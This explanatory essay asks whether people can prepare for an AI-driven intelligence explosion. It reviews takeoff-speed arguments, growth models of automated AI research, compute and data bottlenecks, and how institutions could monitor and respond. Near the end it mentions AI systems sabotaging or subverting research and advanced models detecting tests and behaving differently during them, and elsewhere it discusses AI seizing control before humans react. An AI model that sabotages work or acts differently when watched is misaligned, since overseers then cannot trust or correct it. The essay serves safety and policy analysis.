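# Whether anyone can prepare for a rapid intelligence explosion

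## What an intelligence explosion is and what preparing for one would mean

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen within months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in popular books, on internet forums and in science fiction. AI companies and governments have recently become concerned about it because AI systems now do a growing share of the work to build their successors. People disagree about whether those who see an explosion coming can prepare for it, or whether any plan made beforehand would fail.

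### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be even better designers, and their successors would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

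Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop this proviso. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, along with Good's failed forecast that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

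In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. The argument also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between a person and a machine, which Chalmers grants is open to question. He reads "soon after" as "within decades", while allowing that "within years" would not be unreasonable, so someone could accept every premise without expecting years of progress within months.

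An intelligence explosion also doesn't need a machine as capable as Good's to start. In the version now under discussion, AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, their work improves AI software (the algorithms, training data and code), and the improved systems then do more and better research. This software feedback loop could run quickly because a company can start using a better program almost at once, whereas better chips require years of construction and manufacturing.

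*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) is the fullest recent account of the loop. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge the evidence preliminary but serious, and they urge governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, to develop ways of steering and constraining an explosion, and to prepare society to adapt to one.

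They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Whether an AI workforce of that size would speed up progress or only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas depends on what economists call the returns to research effort.

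The onset is the point at which AI-driven acceleration begins. Chan and colleagues think it had not yet come when they wrote, because the productivity gains from automation still fell short of what an explosion requires, though newer systems were probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic measured this itself, and the share of work AI completes doesn't show how much faster the research is going. Chan and colleagues also admit that nobody has a precise way of telling when an explosion is under way, and most of the relevant data is inside the companies, so the onset could pass without anyone outside them noticing.

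### How long a takeoff lasts

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is measured by the calendar time it takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

People now often call a takeoff of a year or two fast, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. An eighteen-month takeoff can therefore be called fast, moderate or slow, and some disagreements about "fast takeoff" are about what the term means.

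What people could do during a takeoff matters more than how it is labelled. In a takeoff of days, nobody could pass a law, build a vaccine plant or negotiate a treaty, so anything that helps would have to be in place already. In two years, people could do some of this, though probably badly. Thirty years would leave time for several attempts through ordinary politics. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws the same contrast between AI that could take control of the world before any human reacts and AI whose abilities grow over many decades, which call for very different approaches.

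### What counts as preparing

Preparation means action taken before the onset of an intelligence explosion that improves how things go afterward. Reaction means action that people first devise after the onset. An emergency plan that a ministry writes this year and first uses in the middle of an explosion is therefore preparation, because it was devised beforehand. Chan and colleagues want governments to make many measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, since progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Because the onset is hard to spot, a ministry that waits for clear proof before drafting anything may believe it is preparing when it is already reacting.

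*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the broadest case for preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and would force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. They think the outcome depends on more than whether advanced AI does what its makers intend, and they list measures that people could begin today.

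Some of those measures are specific preparation, which aims at a single foreseen development. One example is early work on the rights of digital beings, meaning AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. That work is wasted if no such beings ever exist. General preparation helps people handle many developments, including ones that nobody has thought of. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building and testing AI tools that help groups reason and decide together. Such tools would be as useful in a pandemic as in a dispute over territory in space.

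Being prepared is a matter of degree. A measure might cut the chance of some disaster from 20% to 17%, and the disaster may still happen. The outcome alone would not show whether the measure worked or whether the effort was wasted.

### Two opposed claims

The strongest case that people can prepare does not need a detailed forecast. Its main point is that speed makes early action more valuable. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a society that starts work only after dangerous capabilities arrive will not have the safeguards when it needs them. Some opportunities also close. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. A plausible reason is that rivals may sign while each still fears losing, but a clear winner would have little reason to. People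 are also seldom completely ignorant about the future. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's observation that there is a great deal of room between exact foreknowledge and having no clue.

The opposing claim is that an explosion would make any planning futile. People would be planning for a world shaped largely by minds more capable than their own. They would also have to carry out their plans at human speed, among systems that think faster and may act against the plans. If that is right, working harder or starting earlier would not help, and anyone who felt prepared would be mistaken.

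This second claim bundles together three others, and they need separate answers.

One objection is that the change would be too fast to respond to. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early version of it. He warned that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, and that they may lose control because they act too slowly, like a driver who reacts too late to keep the car from hitting a wall. By itself, this is an argument against relying on reaction, not against preparing in advance, as the driver could have done by fitting better brakes the week before. Wiener himself concluded that human understanding of machines should develop in step with what the machines can do. Speed does threaten preparations that stand idle until a person decides to use them.

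A different claim, associated mainly with Vinge, is that the change would be too strange to foresee. He thought the future beyond that point was unknowable. This would most weaken specific preparation, since nobody can design a measure for something nobody has imagined. But a plan can leave many details open. Good (1962) saw no need to work out how several such machines would communicate, because they would suggest the method themselves. He still thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. Whether or not that plan was wise, it did not depend on knowing how the machines would work.

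Another claim is that the change would be too powerful for any measure to matter. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports his comparison with gorillas, which live close to annihilation alongside a more intelligent fellow primate. Ten years' warning that humans were coming would not have helped the gorillas. But people, unlike the gorillas, will build at least the first systems in the series. A measure that changes what they build, or whether they build it, takes effect while people are still more powerful than the systems. The claim holds in full only if those early choices have no effect on the later systems.

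An intelligence explosion could be fast without being incomprehensible or leaving people unable to do anything about it, so evidence of speed is not enough to establish the other two. A takeoff of a few months might bring mostly familiar problems, such as break-ins to computer networks, in much greater numbers. A takeoff spread over thirty years would leave plenty of time to respond but might still end with AI that no human institution can restrain.

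### A test for whether a measure is worthwhile

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the chance of an explosion, L the loss at stake if one comes, and e the share of that loss that a particular measure would avert. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but someone has to pay the measure's cost, C, whether or not the explosion comes. The measure is worthwhile if the saving exceeds the cost:

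p × e × L > C

Set L at 1,000 and C at 1, in whatever unit one likes.

| View | p | e | p × e × L | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion is possible and the measure helps a little | 10% | 2% | 2 | Yes |
| An explosion is very unlikely | 1% | 2% | 0.2 | No |
| An explosion is nearly certain and planning is nearly hopeless | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | No |

People who doubt takeoff and people who call planning hopeless both decline to prepare, but they agree on almost nothing else. The doubters dispute p. For example, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that scientific and engineering projects do not go from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman results in days or hours. This is a reasonable objection to a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, but it has much less force against an explosion that compresses years of progress into months. Anyone persuaded by it should therefore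 lower p for the shortest takeoffs and leave the rest of the estimate roughly unchanged.

Even if p is low, a large L can make up for it. Chalmers, who in 2010 would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, held that even a small chance of an explosion made it worth asking whether people could influence the outcome. But his argument would not persuade someone who sets e at zero, since zero times any loss is still zero. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, accepted that its own attempts to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

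The hopeless view is right only if e is very close to zero. With p at 90% and L at 1,000, a measure that costs 1 is worth taking if it averts more than about 0.11% of the loss. Someone who holds the hopeless view must therefore claim that even the best measure available at that cost would avert less than this, which is a much stronger claim than that most plans will fail.

The arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. If L is the loss from human extinction, it is so large that a guess of one in a million for e will justify almost any expense, yet nobody can tell whether e is one in a million or zero. The value of e can also be negative. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed powers to restrain AI research could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Such a measure might add to the loss it was meant to prevent.

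## How fast a takeoff could be

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, improving its own design in one laboratory, might go from unremarkable to more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms trade and copy, so no single project would get far ahead, even if the world economy began to grow much faster. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sided partly with Hanson. He predicted a "slow" takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any economic change on record.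 A takeoff without any sudden jump could therefore still be over in a few years.

### What sets the speed

Recent work on the question mostly uses growth models from economics. The model in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper has two main quantities. A is the quality of AI software, and E is the effective amount of research labour that goes into improving it. Software then improves at the rate

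dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software makes an AI system cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more automated researchers. If it makes training cheaper instead, a company gets more capable researchers rather than more of them, and one has to assume that their effective number rises in proportion, which Chan and colleagues admit is questionable. Either way E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the first equation gives

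dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. One can think of r, the returns to research effort, as the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Chan and colleagues average historical estimates from three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes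 about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r. The table below shows the same calculation for r = 1 and r = 0.8 (with β still at 1.01 and λ lowered to 0.81).

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.8 |
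| All nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 76 |

The same 512-fold improvement takes less than a year and a half in one case and more than six years in another.

The λ in this example is also suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Whether progress accelerates depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Halving both numbers leaves r at 1.39 but delays the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 32. In the halved case, software would also have to double 17 times to reach that pace, making it about 130,000 times better than at the start, and that much improvement may not be possible.

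### The size of the automated workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

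The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, the same chips could run only 200,000 copies instead of 20 million. The chips presumably include those that serve OpenAI's customers, so running all the copies would mean giving up most of the company's revenue. The copies would also probably share many ideas and blind spots, which makes 20 million of them worth less than 20 million different people. But even 200,000 copies would far outnumber any AI company's current research staff.

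The worked example leaves out this jump. It starts at today's pace and changes pace only through the feedback loop, although replacing thousands of people with a much larger automated workforce should speed up progress straight away. The omission matters most when r is below 1. Suppose that r is 0.8 but automation makes progress ten times faster at the outset. The nine doublings then take under eight months instead of more than six years, and AI is still improving almost three times as fast as today when they end. Chan and colleagues count only a self-sustaining acceleration as a software-driven explosion, but a burst that fades after a year would look much the same to a government trying to keep up while it lasted.

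So a fast takeoff is possible even if r is below 1. It also isn't guaranteed if r is above 1, because the model leaves out several things that could slow research.

### Diminishing returns

The λ and β in the example come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. The interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for a third subfield, so only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

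Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects other published estimates, whose central values range from 0.8 to 4. The lowest, 0.83, comes from computer chess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, gives a range of 1 to 4.

These numbers may be too high, because they come from years in which companies were also using rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Some improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If computing power had stayed constant, the same researchers might have achieved much less. The numbers may also be too low, because most of the estimates leave out anything developers do after the main training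 run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a huge number of mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one, so they leave out some of the benefit of making AI systems more capable. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who publish in a field, which could make their estimate of r too high or too low.

The evidence seems to suggest that r is near 1, and more likely above 1 than below. This close to 1, small errors in the data could change whether we predict that the loop will speed up or die out.

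### Computing power and data

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. It can in their baseline model, but not in their other model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced systems. In that model, labour and computing power are complements, so additional researchers end up waiting for experiments to run.

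Chan and colleagues say that if the second model is right, a software-driven explosion is impossible on the available data. Better algorithms alone would not remove the shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. Each experiment would still be just as small relative to the system it is meant to inform.

Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the systems. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and an automated workforce might get much better at this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so a shortage would affect the largest part of the budget. The paper suggests that companies could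 measure how much a shortage would slow them down by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips. A cheaper way would be to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

Computing power for training could also run short. If better algorithms work mainly in very large training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips will eventually have algorithms it can't take advantage of. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which capabilities then stop improving, however good the algorithms get. AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips, which creates another, slower feedback loop.

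A shortage of data could limit progress more in some fields than in others. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models produce attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change training code and see whether the result improves. It suits biology less well, because checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

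An uneven takeoff is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while getting better at medicine or management at about the present rate. That could change if a discovery in the narrow areas, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, carried over to the rest.

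### Tasks that resist automation

Some research tasks may stay with people for a long time, and computer scientists have a standard formula, Amdahl's law, for what that does to overall speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives the example of AI that does 40% of a job 90 times faster, which makes the whole job only about 65% faster. If people still have to do 10% of the work at their usual pace, even infinitely fast AI can't speed up the job more than tenfold.

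But the limit rises as AI takes on more tasks. It is a hundredfold at 99% automation and a thousandfold at 99.9%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, examines this in a setting with both software and hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that automation that advances fast enough could in principle set off an explosion despite the remaining bottlenecks.

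Tadepalli tries to measure whether AI is advancing fast enough for an intelligence explosion. He objects to the standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, an explosion requires both capability, meaning that AI quickly takes over the remaining human tasks, and efficiency, meaning that each chip does more and more work on the tasks AI already performs. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. Capability isn't enough by itself either, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks and the automated workforce never grows.

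Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the share of work that needs people would fall to about 6% of its starting level in a little over a year.

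About half of that growth came from bigger training runs, which a software-only explosion could not count on. After removing that half, Tadepalli estimates a return for capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), where anything above 1 is enough. His return for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). If he is right, the tasks AI can't yet do are less of an obstacle than the amount of work developers can get out of each chip.

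One weakness here is that Tadepalli assumes tasks are harder for AI the longer they take a person. Choosing which research question to pursue may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, yet it could still be one of the last things AI learns to do well. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at this kind of judgement too. In an Anthropic test described by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Anthropic ran the test on its own model, so an outside replication would be very valuable.

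Cunningham and colleagues also think that short growth spurts are likely. AI may be very good at improving one part of the process, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already reaches 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency before the spurt ends. An outside observer might easily mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion.

### Steps that take time however many workers there are

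The longest training runs take three months or more, but in the example with r = 1.39, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, which is too short for such a run. For progress to continue at ten times today's pace, each three-month run would have to bring nearly seven doublings, a hundredfold gain. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could get around this by improving the same model after its main training, or by making training so efficient that it takes less time. They don't know how much either would help.

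The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months. Nobody takes that literally, but people sometimes take it as a sign of how extreme the growth would be. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI improves in rounds, because each system has to exist before it can help build the next. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough.

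In an early toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, automated researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. If each doubling takes at least a week, at most 208 fit into the same four years.

Growth can still be fast with a minimum generation time, because each round can bring a larger gain than the one before. Ord finds it plausible that AI would first shorten the rounds from human speed towards machine speed, which would raise the growth rate. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a steady but very high rate. It would eventually level off because of limits in the chips, the algorithms, the training data or intelligence itself, and this could happen well short of anything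 like perfect intelligence.

Other delays arise because some work has to be done in sequence. If ten experiments each take a week, and each depends on the result of the last, they take ten weeks with one researcher or with a million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how such limits change the standard model, using the analysis in Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Historical growth rates are no longer enough to predict whether the loop explodes, because that also depends on how much research can be done in parallel. Chan and colleagues note that growth models like the one above have a track record only for research that grew by a few percent a year, and may not apply to a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

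Large teams also have a problem that software engineers call Brooks's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends it to teams of people and AI systems, where the effort spent on communication rises with the square of the team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and a thousand workers form almost 500,000. AI systems can read one another's notes very quickly, so communication would take less effort per pair than it does for people, but it would still take some.

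All this counts heavily against a takeoff in hours or days, which would need a loop that runs in seconds or minutes and keeps producing gains round after round. An AI agent can rewrite the scaffold, the program that manages how a model works through a task, almost instantly, but Ord expects these quick gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Loops that take months, such as improving training methods, could produce a takeoff in a year or two but are very unlikely to produce one in a weekend.

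### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI would bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. This claim is about technology in general and does not depend on the software feedback loop continuing.

The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Each year, the computing power used in the largest training runs rises about 4.5-fold, better algorithms make that power go about three times as far, and improvements after training add perhaps another threefold. AI does little of the world's research now, so its growth hardly affects the total research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. People are already driving these trends by buying chips and improving algorithms,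 and the argument for a fast takeoff depends only on the trends continuing past that point.

Under the same kind of growth equation as before, the level of technology depends on accumulated research effort, so a century of progress takes the same total effort whether it happens over a hundred years or ten. Suppose research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year. Over a century, it would add up to roughly 1,240 years of work at today's level. Doing that work in ten years would require about 124 times today's effort throughout the decade. If researchers often duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.5), the figure is closer to 950 times.

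If AI matched human research effort and AI effort then grew tenfold a year, total effort would pass 100 times today's level after two years and 1,000 times after three. That growth rate is well below the combined trend that MacAskill and Moorhouse report.

The step from research effort to technology is harder to defend. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a process tenfold requires making at least 90% of it enormously faster. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those are clinical trials that nobody can shorten, even perfect AI can only reduce the total to six years. Research on several thousand drugs at once would produce more new drugs each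 year, but the first would still take six years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speed-up would be uneven. They expect it to be greatest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller in particle physics or drug development. They also expect industry to expand explosively, which would provide more laboratories and equipment. That would allow researchers to run more experiments, but it wouldn't shorten the time each one takes.

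So a century of progress in a decade is believable for the first group of fields and doubtful for the second. The average pace across all technology depends on how much technology AI can test without waiting for physical processes, which the growth rates of AI labour don't measure.

### Where the measurements stand

AI now does a great deal of AI research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures are much weaker evidence of faster research than they seem. If writing code makes up 30% of the work, writing it eight times as fast would speed up the whole by about 36%, assuming the extra lines are as useful as the old ones. The same limit applies to Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research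 work done by AI.

METR's time horizon measures progress more directly. It used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This apparent acceleration didn't necessarily come from the feedback loop, since companies were also spending far more on computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to check whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their data, research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly triple each year, and a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself without more people or chips, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

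The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the recent Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI made little difference at the start of the period, which implies that productivity grew by about 9% per point. They think fourfold is very probably an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point.

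The current return could be higher than the average, however. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold increase, the current return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and a company would hardly do that if the newer models were no more useful than the old ones. The loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet, but Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it soon could.

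In August 2025, forecasters thought a rapid acceleration was fairly unlikely. METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Most of the automation at Anthropic happened after they answered.

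Tadepalli's October 2026 simulation is the newest estimate. He drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49% of them led to a software-driven explosion. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the ranges reflect what researchers happen to have published. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so an explosion is probably somewhat less likely than the simulation suggests.

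Nearly half of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result comes from one number, the rate at which developers get more work out of the same chips. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for this rate ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli had to infer it partly from the falling prices of openly available models, because the companies that could measure it directly on their best systems haven't published the data. Even a precise figure would describe only the present, and Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can't settle whether growth will eventually explode.

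## Whether institutions could respond in time

Parliaments, regulators and company boards are slow, and an intelligence explosion might be over before any of them had finished making a decision. People who think preparation is hopeless often start from this point. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A takeoff would be shorter than the time institutions need to respond.
2. If people can't respond to something in time, they can't prepare for it.
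3. So people can't prepare for a takeoff.

Premise 1 may well be true of some takeoffs and some institutions. Premise 2 is false, because it confuses preparation with reaction. A flood wall, for example, protects a town even if nobody reacts to the flood. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more modern example. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Officials could not have stepped in quickly enough during the crash, but they could write a rule for machines to apply in the next one. They did so only after a crash had shown them the problem, though,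 and an intelligence explosion might not be preceded by a similar warning.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff would give politics time to adapt, but that in a fast one people would have almost no chance to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on what they had already put in place. According to the Oxford Martin School's announcement of the book (2014), he thought humans' one advantage was that they make the first move and might be able to set the starting conditions so that they survive the explosion.

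Bostrom's inference shows that early work matters more in a fast takeoff, but not that any of it will succeed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that specific research done now may turn out to be useless, because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would see the threat much more clearly, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public concern might lead to hundreds of times as much work. In a fast takeoff, people would have only the early work to rely on.

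A narrower version of the argument from speed holds up. Some preparations work only if people act at the right moment. A flood siren, for example, helps only those who wake up and have somewhere to go. Many of the measures that Chan and colleagues want governments to draw up in advance also depend on someone activating them. Having a draft ready saves months, but officials still have to notice what is happening, decide, act and wait for the action to take effect. These four steps make up an institution's response time, and each can fail separately.

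### Noticing that it has begun

An explosion can begin without a clear starting date. In the worked example with r = 1.39, progress after six months is only about 46% faster than at the onset. A company could produce a similar rise by buying more chips. After a year progress is 2.7 times as fast, which would be hard to explain away, but the model's equations break down only seven months later. People also get used to gradual improvement, so if each new system is somewhat better than the last and arrives somewhat sooner, no single release gives ministers a reason to put other work aside.

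AI companies hold most of the evidence, and current reporting laws do little to make them disclose it. Chan and colleagues note that these laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. They suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

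*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for tracking how far AI research and development has been automated. Some come from experiments, such as testing whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research. Others come from staff surveys, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, or company accounts. The paper picks out four as promising candidates for confidential reports to governments, though each could rise for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion.

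| Indicator | What a change might mean | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing staff | Chips cost more, or the company is doing bigger training runs |
| How a company divides its computing power | More of it goes to running automated researchers | Staff are trying out a new product |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | People are handing over choices about training and release | Staff ask for a second opinion and still decide for themselves |
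| Incidents in which AI systems subvert research | The systems need much more supervision | Better monitoring catches more of them |

The paper therefore recommends reading the indicators together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in AI-generated work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Both are relevant to what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Some standard tests also have problems. Developers' benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing good systems from better ones, and advanced models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them.

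Even with perfect measurements, no one would know when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that indicators of automation have no set value that marks excessive risk. Anthropic, for example, has published several such figures but has not proposed thresholds at which they would trigger limits. Retrospective counts of defects also arrive late, because reviewers have to find the defects first.

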